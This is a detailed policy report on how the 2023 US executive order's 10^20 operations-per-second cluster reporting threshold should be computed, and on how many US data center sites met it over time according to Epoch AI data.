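The threshold is also hard to apply to clusters that mix chip generations. A network of 50,000 H100s and 10,000 Blackwell chips reaches about 74% of the threshold at 16 bits. It reaches twice the threshold if the owner counts each chip at its fastest precision without sparsity, but that total adds the H100s' 8-bit operations to Blackwell's 4-bit operations as if they were equivalent.

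The ambiguity explains how the law firm Morrison Foerster arrived at about 50,000 H100s at 16 bits, using the chip's speed with sparsity. Nvidia prints that speed beside the 16-bit label and marks the sparsity only with an asterisk. By coincidence, 50,000 is also about right for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, so the firm's figure could still have given a client the correct threshold. A client that calculated at 16 bits without sparsity, as most engineers would have, needed about 100,000 chips before it had to report.

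### Do integers count?

The order counted "integer or floating-point" operations, and chips do 8-bit arithmetic in both forms. Developers mostly use 8-bit integers to run finished models and rarely to train large ones. A cluster owner could therefore have asked whether a chip's integer speed should count toward training capacity.

Whether integer operations counted made no difference for the H100, which runs 8-bit integer and floating-point operations at the same speed. It did matter for chips that have fast 8-bit integers but no fast 8-bit floating-point format. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor and still common in 2023, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The threshold was about 320,000 A100s if integer operations didn't count and 160,000 if they did. Google's TPU v5p accelerator, launched five weeks after the order, performs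 459 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 918 trillion on 8-bit integers, so the threshold was about 218,000 chips without integer operations and 109,000 with them.

The order's wording favors counting integer operations, since it names them first. But it also limits the capacity to training, and developers hardly ever train with integer operations, so it is hard to see why integer speed should count. The word "or" at least rules out adding the integer and floating-point speeds, which would make no sense anyway on accelerators that use the same circuits for both.

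Whether integer operations count toward the threshold is ceasing to matter with newer chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin's 8-bit integer speed as 250 trillion operations per second, a seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed. At that speed, reaching the threshold with integer operations alone would take 400,000 Rubin chips.

### What "for training AI" could mean

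Many large clusters spend most of their time on inference, or running finished models for customers. The phrase "for training AI" probably did not exempt those clusters, because it describes what the hardware can do rather than how its owner uses it. Sastry and colleagues understood the duty to cover clusters that "could potentially be used" for very large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, likewise refers to clusters "capable of" the threshold speed. An exemption based on purpose would also have been easy to abuse, because an owner can usually switch accelerators from inference to training by loading different software.

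Some hardware would still fall outside the definition. Nvidia sells a rack called Groq 3 LPX to work alongside its Rubin racks and advertises it only for inference. A company with both on one network could fairly have left the Groq chips out of its total.

The phrase "for training AI" is more useful for deciding which of a chip's speeds to count. Combined with "theoretical maximum", it most naturally means the fastest speed at which the chip can train a model. That excludes sparsity, which developers seldom use in training, and formats that work only for inference. For the H100, this leaves 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. A company could have argued that the phrase refers to how developers actually train models, which in October 2023 was mostly at 16 bits. The threshold would then be about 101,000 chips. The text supports the first reading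 somewhat better, but BIS is not known to have published guidance on which one applies.

Under the better reading, fewer chips would be needed to reach the threshold whenever researchers learned to train at lower precision. When Nvidia described its 4-bit format for Blackwell Ultra, a faster version of Blackwell, it recommended the format for inference. Nvidia's Rubin datasheet lists 4-bit inference and 4-bit training speeds separately. If training required at least 8 bits, a cluster of 15,000 ordinary Blackwell chips reached 75% of the threshold. Once developers could train large models at 4 bits, the same cluster reached 150% with no change to its hardware. A company would have had to follow the research literature to know whether its existing machines had become reportable.

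### Ordinary processors and the word "of"

The servers that hold accelerators also contain ordinary processors, which load data and manage the work. The order measured the capacity of "machines", and a machine includes all its processors. But even with their own instructions for AI arithmetic, the two ordinary processors in a typical server with eight H100s add only a few percent to the total at 16 bits. That could push a cluster just under the threshold over it, but the choice of precision affects the total far more.

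The order says "of" 10^20 without specifying "at least" or "more than." Sastry and colleagues and *Governing Through the Cloud* both read it as more than 10^20, which differs from "at least" only for a cluster at exactly 10^20. Because datasheets use round figures, 40,000 Blackwell chips or 25,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits come to exactly that number on paper. But Nvidia's large systems hold 72 of either chip in a rack, and no whole number of racks gives either total.

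### What the proposed rule settled

BIS returned to the capacity test in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, and answered several of these questions in one sentence and a note.

| Question | The order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least, or more than? | "of" 10^20 | "greater than" 10^20 |
| Does sparsity count? | No mention | No: "without sparsity" |
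| How many operations in a multiply-accumulate? | No mention | Two |
| Which operations count? | Integer or floating-point | Any "computational operations", with those two as examples |
| Capacity for what? | "for training AI" | "for AI training", with a definition of training |
| At what precision? | No mention | No mention |

Excluding sparsity narrowed the range for the H100 from a factor of four to a factor of two, so the threshold became either 101,000 or 50,500 chips. The rule on multiply-accumulates confirmed what manufacturers already did and removed an argument for doubling the 101,000 figure. Replacing "integer or floating-point" with a general term and two examples was probably meant to cover any new number format.

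Leaving the precision unspecified mattered more in the draft than it had in the order, because the hardware was changing. Nvidia had announced Blackwell six months before the draft and made its 4-bit speed a main selling point. Without sparsity, the threshold could be 40,000 Blackwell chips or 10,000, depending on the precision. For Rubin, which came later, it would have been anything from 25,000 to 2,900. BIS didn't say which precision to use. A company could have read "theoretical maximum" to mean the fastest precision on the datasheet, which would have given one answer for each chip, but the words "for AI training" left room to argue that the fastest format didn't count.

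The new definition of training made that argument harder to resolve. It covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including the later stages in which developers refine a working model. In one such method, reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were. Producing the answers is inference, which developers can run at lower precision than the adjustments. It is unclear whether the chip's speed at that lower precision is a speed "for AI training". The trade association CCIA complained that the definition lacked clarity and asked BIS to list the activities that companies did not have to report. Its complaint concerned which work on models was reportable, but the same definition would also have governed how the capacity of clusters was measured.

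### A measure that handles precision

BIS already had a formula that deals with most of this problem. On 25 October 2023, five days before President Biden signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security published new export controls on advanced chips. They rely on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)

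The factor of 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations, so the first two terms multiplied together give the speed on the datasheet. The H100 gets the same score at 16 bits (989.5 × 16 = 15,832) and at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The score is also the same for 8-bit integers.

Under the notes to the TPP formula, exporters must ignore sparsity and, if different precisions give different scores, use the highest. The H100's 64-bit arithmetic, for example, scores only 4,288, so that score isn't used. The draft's note on multiply-accumulates uses the same equation as the TPP notes, D = A × B + C, and also cites industry convention. BIS almost certainly copied that note and the exclusion of sparsity from the TPP notes, but left out the rule on precision.

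Expressing the cluster threshold in TPP would have required a different number. If officials had 16-bit arithmetic in mind, 10^20 operations per second corresponds to a total TPP of 1.6 billion. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach that total.

| Accelerator | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips needed for a total of 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none | 101,100 |
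| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 20,920 | none | 76,500 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 11,400 |

The rule about using the highest score gives each chip a single count. It matters mainly for Rubin, the only chip whose score depends much on precision. Adding up a cluster's total would have been simple too. Under the export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, companies applying for a license must already calculate an item's total TPP by adding the TPP of each chip in it.

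A threshold in TPP would not have reflected the gain from training at 8 bits. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, but a developer who manages to train at 8 bits gets nearly as much from each operation and finishes much sooner. Still, a TPP threshold would have let an owner and an official work out the same answer separately, which the order's test didn't.

BIS still uses the measure. In January 2026 it relaxed its licensing policy for sales to China and Macau of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, and named the MI325X as one of them. AMD's advertised speed gives that chip a TPP of 20,918, so officials and manufacturers evidently calculate TPP the same way.

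The Commerce Department had already dealt with precision in its export controls on computers. These once used a formula called composite theoretical performance, which combined operations of different lengths into one score. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) announced a replacement that counted only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. The department wrote that including operations on short numbers helped make the old formula needlessly complicated, "with no offsetting benefit to national security". Officials had considered alternatives since 1999, including counting processors, and found that all of them raised definitional problems or demanded more from manufacturers.

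The 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which KPMG (2022) quoted for exporters, already followed the logic of TPP, because its 64-bit and 32-bit thresholds are equal when multiplied by the number of bits (100 × 64 = 200 × 32). BIS gave no reason for leaving precision out, but it is very unlikely to have overlooked it through inexperience, since its own regulations contained three examples of how to account for it.

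A later proposal avoids the problem by using a particular chip as the unit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a 2025 plan that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The paper equates that to 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion per chip, the H100's speed at 16 bits without sparsity. On that scale, the order's threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. The unit is easy to understand, but someone still has to decide how many H100s a Rubin chip counts as. Based on the table of speeds above, the number could be anywhere from about 4 at 16 bits to about 9 at 8 bits.

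### The requests for one counting method

In their comments on the proposed rule, two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA, asked BIS for a consistent way to measure computing power. SIIA wrote that there were several ways to calculate it, each with advantages and drawbacks, and that thresholds could work only if companies measured it in reasonably consistent ways.

Both associations recommended the Frontier Model Forum principles, which address the model threshold of 10^26 operations. The principles help a developer estimate the total computation in a training run, and SIIA recommended them specifically for deciding which models a company had to report. A developer can make that estimate in two main ways. For a common type of model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text in the training data. The developer can also multiply the number of chips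 by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

Neither method gives the speed of a cluster. The first doesn't involve hardware. The second starts from the chip's peak speed, so the developer must choose a precision, but the choice is easier after a training run because the developer knows which precision it used. The cluster test applied to machines that might never have trained anything, so their owners had to choose a precision using only the datasheet and the words "for training AI."

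CCIA's request was broad enough to include clusters, since it came under a heading about the thresholds for both. But neither association mentioned precision or asked BIS to extend TPP from chips to clusters.

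## How many sites met the definition

The government has not published a count of the clusters that met the order's definition. Companies filed their reports under the Defense Production Act. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

Public data allow a rough estimate. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about six US sites had passed 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and possibly none had at 16-bit precision. By June 2026, 31 known sites had passed that threshold at 8-bit precision and 23 at 16-bit precision.

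### Zero to 15 companies

The only official estimate is in the proposed rule of September 2024, where BIS wrote that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The estimate appears in a passage about small businesses, because US law requires agencies to consider whether a new rule would burden many of them. A wide range was enough for that purpose, since BIS said every company above the thresholds was a well-resourced technology company.

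The range is a poor guide to the number of sites because it counts companies, and a company with a dozen reportable sites would count once. It also combines the two thresholds, so it would include a company that had trained a very large model on rented machines and had no cluster. BIS added that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". If so, most of the companies in the range, assuming there were any, must have qualified because of their clusters.

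The lower bound of zero is odd because BIS had sent its mandatory survey more than seven months earlier. But the survey went to model developers and may have missed companies that only rented out machines. BIS may also have kept the range wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it in confidence. Or officials may have been unsure which precision to use. At 16 bits, no US site in the public data exceeded the threshold that month.

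### Epoch AI's two datasets

The best public evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has compiled one dataset of computing clusters and another of data centers.

Pilz and colleagues built the first, originally under the name "AI Supercomputers". According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), they searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract cluster names from the resulting articles, and added entries from public rankings of supercomputers. They then looked up each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. To qualify, a cluster needed at least 1% of the speed of the largest one known when it opened.

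This dataset suits the order's definition in one respect, because it lists 8-bit and 16-bit speeds separately, both without sparsity. But Epoch AI estimates that it includes only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of early 2025. Coverage also varies by company, from 43% of Meta's chips and 20% of Microsoft's to less than 4% of Google's TPU accelerators. The starting dates tend to be late, often by a few months, because Epoch by default uses the first date on which it could confirm that a cluster was running. Epoch no longer recommends the dataset, and its *GPU clusters* page directs readers to the newer one.

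Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center dataset describes how researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images and then estimate its electrical power, often from the cooling equipment outside. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Their model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these figures, almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

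Next, the researchers work out which accelerators the owner was probably installing at the time. They estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, then multiply that number by the speed of one chip to get the speed of the site. A few owners have disclosed their chips, which makes the power calculation unnecessary. Otherwise, the errors are substantial. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time, or 1.3 for sites that set a record.

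Epoch states the results in H100-equivalents, each equal to 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity. Epoch chose 8 bits because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. This somewhat supports reading "for training AI" as 8-bit speed, though the support is stronger for today than for October 2023.

This dataset began in late 2025 with 13 US sites, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, with a likely range of 30% to 79%.

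Neither dataset records the speed of a site's network. In the newer one, Epoch AI treats buildings as a single data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and have the same operator or hardware owner. The buildings "may or may not be networked together". A site above 10^20 operations per second therefore might meet the definition, or it might hold two smaller clusters that nobody had to report.

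### Counts at four dates

The counts below use Epoch AI's table of estimates for each site over time, published on 11 June 2026. The order's threshold is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s running at 8 bits. Most of the chips involved run half as fast at 16 bits, so a site needs about 101,000 H100-equivalents to meet the threshold at that precision.

| Date | What happened | US sites above 10^20 at 16 bits | US sites above 10^20 at 8 bits |
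|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 | 0 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule | 0 | 2 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 0 | 6 |
| 11 June 2026 | Epoch publishes the table | 23 | 31 |

Epoch's table is reliable for the largest sites only from 2024, but the older cluster dataset provides some support for the zeros for October 2023. Its sample record is for Frontier, a US government supercomputer that reached 1.44 × 10^19 operations per second. That was 92.4% of the speed of the largest cluster Epoch knew of in May 2022, which Microsoft had built for GPT-4. The GPT-4 cluster must therefore have reached about 1.56 × 10^19 at its fastest precision, or 16% of the order's threshold. To meet the threshold by October 2023, someone would have had to build a cluster more than six times as fast within 17 months.

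Epoch's growth trend for the largest sites also suggests that no site met the definition in October 2023. The trend starts in August 2024, but extending it back to October 2023 gives about 36,000 H100-equivalents for the largest site, or 72% of the threshold at 8 bits and 36% at 16. Google is the most likely exception, since the cluster dataset covers so few of its chips. One unknown site could have exceeded the threshold at 8 bits, but very probably none did at 16.

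**September 2024.** The two sites that met the definition when counting 8-bit operations belonged to Google and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch dates a third site, also Google's, to two days after BIS published the proposed rule. These counts fit the official range of zero to 15 companies, but the range is so wide that almost any count would fit.

In January 2025, four of the six sites were less than 30% above the threshold, well within Epoch's margin of error. Other sites may also have met the definition. *Power & grid demand*, a web page about electricity for data centers, reproduces the 25 largest entries in Epoch's cluster dataset, including a Meta cluster of 100,000 H100s and an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same arithmetic speed. Neither cluster appears in the June 2026 table. The reproduced entries have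 no dates, so either cluster may have opened after the order ended.

At 8 bits, between two and nine sites met the definition, depending on how many of the doubtful cases are counted. The nine include a Google site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, that Epoch estimates at 38,000 H100-equivalents. At 16 bits, the range is zero to four.

The June 2026 count of 31 sites at 8 bits is likely to be an undercount. Errors in the size of individual sites could move the count to anywhere from 27 to 35 at 8 bits, and from 17 to 27 at 16, but missing sites are a bigger problem. The June table covered only about 26% of the world's capacity as of March. If the rest were spread over sites like the ones Epoch AI had found, the 8-bit count would be close to 120. That is much too high as a best guess, because Epoch looked for the largest sites first and concentrated on the United States. But the table listed 56 sites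 worldwide, and Epoch was tracking 86 by September, according to its *AI data centers*.

It is also out of date. The June table listed three more US sites as due to open before the end of that month, each large enough to meet the definition under both readings.

### The first sites to pass

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Share of threshold at 8 bits | Share at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 11 August 2024 | 80,000 | 158% | 79% |
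| xAI, Colossus 1, Tennessee | 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 198% | 99% |
| Google, New Albany, Ohio | 13 September 2024 | 54,000 | 107% | 53% |
| STACK Infrastructure NVA02, Virginia | 1 October 2024 | 61,000 | 121% | 60% |
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 19 November 2024 | 65,000 | 129% | 64% |
| Microsoft, Goodyear, Arizona | 16 January 2025 | 58,000 | 115% | 57% |
| Colossus 1, expanded | 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 396% | 198% |
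| Microsoft, Project Osmium | 1 March 2025 | 150,000 | 297% | 148% |

Measured at 8-bit speed, Google's site in Papillion was the first to pass the threshold, more than nine months after Biden signed the order. Epoch doesn't give the number of chips there, but it would have been about 172,000 if they were all TPU v5p accelerators. Google's accelerators of that period reached their 8-bit speed only on integers, so Papillion passed only if integer operations count toward capacity "for training AI", which is a second doubtful reading of the order. If they don't count, the site was at 79% of the threshold, and Colossus 1 was the first to pass.

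Colossus 1 is a firmer case because xAI disclosed its chips. In September 2024 it had 100,000 H100s, with a combined 8-bit speed about twice the threshold. Excluding Google's integer speeds also removes three of the six sites in the January 2025 count, leaving Colossus 1, Microsoft's site in Goodyear and the STACK building. Epoch does not name the owner of the hardware in the STACK building.

If operations are counted at 16-bit precision, Colossus 1 was the first cluster to meet the definition, but only after it expanded to 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues think these were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and put the total at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second. Epoch dates the expansion to 17 February 2025, four weeks after the order ended, so it is quite possible that no cluster in the country met the definition at this precision while the order was in force. But Epoch's dates for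 record-setting sites can be off by three months, so the expansion may have happened before the order ended.

The first phase of Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s, which reach 9.895 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, about 1% short of the threshold. Meta's 100,000 H100s fell short by the same amount. The older dataset also lists 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft and OpenAI cluster at Goodyear, which would put it about 1% short too, but the newer dataset lists only 58,000 H100 equivalents there. Tesla's Cortex, with 50,000 H100s, was about 1% short at 8 bits.

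In 2023 Morrison Foerster predicted that the order would encourage some companies to build clusters just under the thresholds, as Nvidia once designed chips to fall just under an export limit. Coincidence is a much better explanation for these four clusters, even though they fit that prediction. Companies buy or announce chips in round numbers, and the H100's speed happens to be just under a round number too. A company trying to stay below the threshold would have wanted a margin bigger than 1%, since counting the servers' ordinary processors could put the cluster over it, as could a real total of 101,100 chips behind an announced 100,000.

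### The guesses of October 2023

The order did not specify a numerical precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out at the time, so anyone working out whom it affected had to choose one. An online forum post, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, put the threshold at around 50,000 H100s, "which only two companies currently have". The post credits the calculation to a Twitter user called nearcyan and doesn't show the working.

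The same post uses two different speeds for the H100. It converts the model threshold of 10^26 operations into about 28 million hours of work by one H100, which implies 992 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the chip's 16-bit speed without sparsity. But the post's 50,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second only if each runs at 2,000 trillion, which is twice as fast.

It isn't clear whether nearcyan mistakenly used the speed with sparsity, as Morrison Foerster did when it reached the same figure the next month, or deliberately used 8-bit speed for clusters.

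The claim about two companies is harder to check because the post doesn't name them. The claim may well have been right about how many H100s each company owned in total. But the definition applied to machines in a single datacenter, and Epoch's data show no site with 50,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024. The post probably misled readers who took it to mean that two companies would have to report a cluster right away.

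### The largest site in 2026

In September 2026 the largest operating site by electrical power was Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. Converting that into operations per second takes three assumptions:

- Every accelerator is a Blackwell chip of the kind in Nvidia's GB200 system, rated at 1,200 watts.
- Each chip needs 1.74 times its rated power once its share of servers, networking and other equipment counts. This is Epoch's factor, and it gives 2,088 watts per chip.
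- Each chip performs 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, without sparsity.

At 2,088 watts per chip, the site's 946 megawatts would power about 453,000 chips. Together they would reach 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits, or 11 times the order's threshold. They would reach 2.3 × 10^21 at 8 bits, or 23 times the threshold, and 45 times the threshold at 4 bits.

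Epoch AI (2026) puts the site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which is 22 times the threshold at 8 bits and 11 times at 16. The close match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation because both calculations use the same power estimate. Epoch says such estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. On that basis, Colossus 2 is between 8 and 16 times the threshold at 16 bits.

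An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has replaced Colossus 2 as the site with the most power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists it at about 1,037 megawatts. That month, Epoch still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than those in Colossus 2.

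### How a fixed number takes in more sites

Epoch estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The estimate is based on only ten data points, several of them successive expansions of the same sites. When Epoch varied the data at random to reflect the uncertainty in each data point, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth, by a factor of 2.5 a year, for leading clusters from 2019 to early 2025.

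When sites grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, a fixed threshold at first covers only the largest site, and later also covers the many sites that are a few years behind it. At that rate, a site one-tenth as fast as the record holder is about 23 months behind. In September 2024, a site had to be at least half as fast as the record holder to meet the threshold at 8-bit precision. By late May 2026, it had to be only one-fifteenth as fast. The record holder was then Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, with 760,000 H100-equivalents.

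The number of known US sites above the threshold at 8 bits rose from six in January 2025 to 12 at the end of June, 20 at the end of December and 31 the following June. At 16 bits, it rose from zero to five, 11 and 23 on the same dates. The 16-bit count runs roughly half a year behind the 8-bit count, as expected if sites double in speed every seven months. Using the stricter 16-bit measure would have delayed growth in the number of reportable sites by only about that long.

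Ownership is much more concentrated. This table groups the sites in the June 2026 count by who owns the hardware.

| Owner | Sites above 10^20 at 8 bits | Sites above 10^20 at 16 bits | Largest site | Times the threshold at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 7 | Pryor (North) | 6 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 4 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 9 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | Prometheus | 15 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 | New Carlisle | 14 |
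| SpaceX | 2 | 2 | Colossus 2 | 11 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 1 | Denton | 2.6 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 | Stargate Abilene | 10 |
| Fluidstack | 1 | 1 | Lake Mariner | 2.2 |
| Not named | 1 | 0 | STACK NVA02 | 1.2 |

The 31 known sites had at most nine owners. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies would therefore still have fitted almost two years later, after the number of known sites had grown from two to 31.

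As chips improve, sites also need less power to qualify. The record for a site's electrical power has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity, which implies that the power needed to reach 10^20 operations per second falls by about 30% a year. With H100s, a site needed about 129 megawatts for its computing hardware to reach the threshold at 16 bits. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, 86 megawatts would be enough, or 43 megawatts at 8 bits.

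As a result, a new site can now meet the definition on either reading and still be too small for Epoch's public data, which include a US site only if it will have roughly 100 megawatts or more for computing when complete. In 2024, a site that met the definition at 16 bits was almost certain to be large enough. Counts of this kind will become less complete unless Epoch lowers its cutoff.

The change also makes the dispute over buildings and campuses less important. Epoch estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses about 147 megawatts. After Epoch's standard allowance for cooling and other overhead, the computers get about 105 megawatts. If the chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a single building passes the threshold at 16 bits, and its owner would have had to report it whether "datacenter" meant the building or the whole campus.

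## Was it the right measure, set at the right level?

The government never published a full argument for its cluster definition, but the proposed rule and supporters' papers make three claims that together form one. Training the most powerful models takes a large concentration of accelerators. A site's peak speed shows whether anyone could do such training there. Very few firms own sites that fast, so a reporting duty burdens almost nobody. If all three claims are true, officials can learn who is able to build a powerful model before anyone builds one, with little burden on firms. Critics have disputed each claim, as well as the 10^20 threshold.

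### Does frontier training need one large site?

Developers have good reasons to put their chips in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists fast links between all the chips, a single maintenance crew, and shared memory that makes a training run less vulnerable to broken hardware.

The same paper tests how far a developer could get without a large site. It models training on small groups of chips, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, that communicate over a home-grade internet connection of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed in the order's network test. Each group trains its own copy of the model for several steps, and the groups then exchange compressed updates. In the simulation, the developer can reach the equivalent of 10^26 operations within two years, using 4,706 groups and about $3.8 billion of hardware. But small groups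 can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer trains it on far more data than is efficient. Corrected for this inefficiency, the result is about as good as that of an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's run. The same 75,000 chips on one fast network could complete a full 10^26 operations in under six weeks, so a developer would spread them out only to avoid detection.

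A developer with several large sites is a better counterexample. Sevilla and Troynikov, whose 2025 study the paper summarizes, concluded that a company could train one model across 23 large data centers connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and using 10 gigawatts of power in total. Frontier training therefore needs many chips and good links between them, but not necessarily a single site. But each of these data centers would draw about 435 megawatts on average, enough to run H100s that exceed the order's threshold several times over. Splitting a run avoids the definition only if every site is much smaller.

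The growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, makes location matter less. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found that the computing used to refine models after their main training run was usually around 1% of the main run and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of the main training run, on the 200,000 chips of Colossus 1. Each copy of a model can produce its answers separately, so distant sites can share this work more easily than the main run. That makes the single-datacenter condition a worse fit for current practice, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

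### Does peak speed show who could train?

No site reaches its peak speed in real training. Meta reported 38–43% of peak for Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, and *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes 34% for a frontier run. These figures are close enough that an official who knows a site's peak speed can estimate its real training speed fairly well. The order caused much more uncertainty by not specifying numerical precision.

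Peak speed also doesn't show whether a site is training a powerful model or answering customers' questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how a cloud company could measure actual use with counters built into the chips, power readings, and records of traffic between machines. The paper still favors using the theoretical peak to decide which customers deserve attention, because few have access to enough hardware for a frontier run and the company can find them from its billing data.

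The alternatives were not ready to replace peak speed in 2023, and most still aren't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that the H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. The paper rates secure on-chip metering as still needing research. Power meters are common and cheap, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A trigger based on measured use would also have required owners to monitor their customers' work to find out whether they had to report.

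A better solution was to use peak speed to decide who reports, then ask those owners how they use their clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recommended this in its comment on the proposed rule. It wanted each owner to list the number and type of chips in a cluster, describe the links between them, and state what share of the cluster's use went to training, running models, and non-AI work.

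Measuring speed also has an advantage over counting operations. A cloud customer could do part of a training run with one provider, move the partly trained model to another, and stay below 10^26 operations at each. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the customer's rate of use would still be visible, and could show that the customer had enough hardware for a run above the threshold.

The order left out memory, which limits the size of model that a small cluster can hold. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have about the same 16-bit speed as 16 H100s but, at 80 gigabytes per chip, about three times as much memory. Someone trying to train a large model under a limit on speed would therefore often choose A100s, so *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends thresholds for speed, memory or both.

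A memory test would have changed little at the order's scale. A cluster of 50,500 H100s has about 4 million gigabytes of memory. Training a model with a trillion weights takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes, plus working space. Any cluster fast enough to require reporting could hold such a model many times over.

Memory speed matters more for running finished models. A chip must read the model's weights from memory as it produces each piece of text, and its arithmetic units are often idle until the weights arrive. Nvidia's H200 reads memory about 40% faster than the H100 but has the same arithmetic speed, so the two chips would count equally under the order's test even though the H200 can serve more customers. A definition of capacity for running models would also need to include memory speed.

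### Are there few enough owners?

The price of the hardware supports the claim that reporting would burden few firms. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the cost of an H100, with its share of the server and network, at about $50,000. At that price, a cluster at the order's threshold costs about $2.5 billion if the threshold refers to 8-bit speed and $5 billion if it refers to 16-bit speed. For a company that can spend this much, reporting a cluster's location and computing power would be a small expense.

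A given computing speed gets cheaper as chips improve, so more firms will be able to afford a cluster above the threshold. So far this has happened slowly. The 31 known US sites above the threshold in June 2026 had at most nine owners, all large companies or specialists in renting out computing power.

A more serious weakness is that the companies that own clusters are often not the ones developing models on them. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's hardware while the order was in force, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. A list of owners would have led officials to the cloud companies first. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats cloud companies as useful intermediaries because they know who their customers are. It recommends that these companies check the identity of domestic customers who train frontier models. Without such a rule, officials who found a large cluster would still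 have had to ask who was using it.

### From cluster speed to a finished model

The two thresholds in the order are linked by time. The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the speed at which the cluster really works:

days = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 86,400)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table applies the formula to a cluster at the order's threshold and to four smaller ones.

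| Peak speed (operations per second) | H100s at 16 bits | Days to 10^26 at full peak | Days to 10^26 at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 101,100 | 12 | 29 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,500 | 23 | 58 |
| 3.3 × 10^19 | 33,700 | 35 | 87 |
| 1.6 × 10^19 | 16,000 | 73 | 183 |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 116 | 289 |

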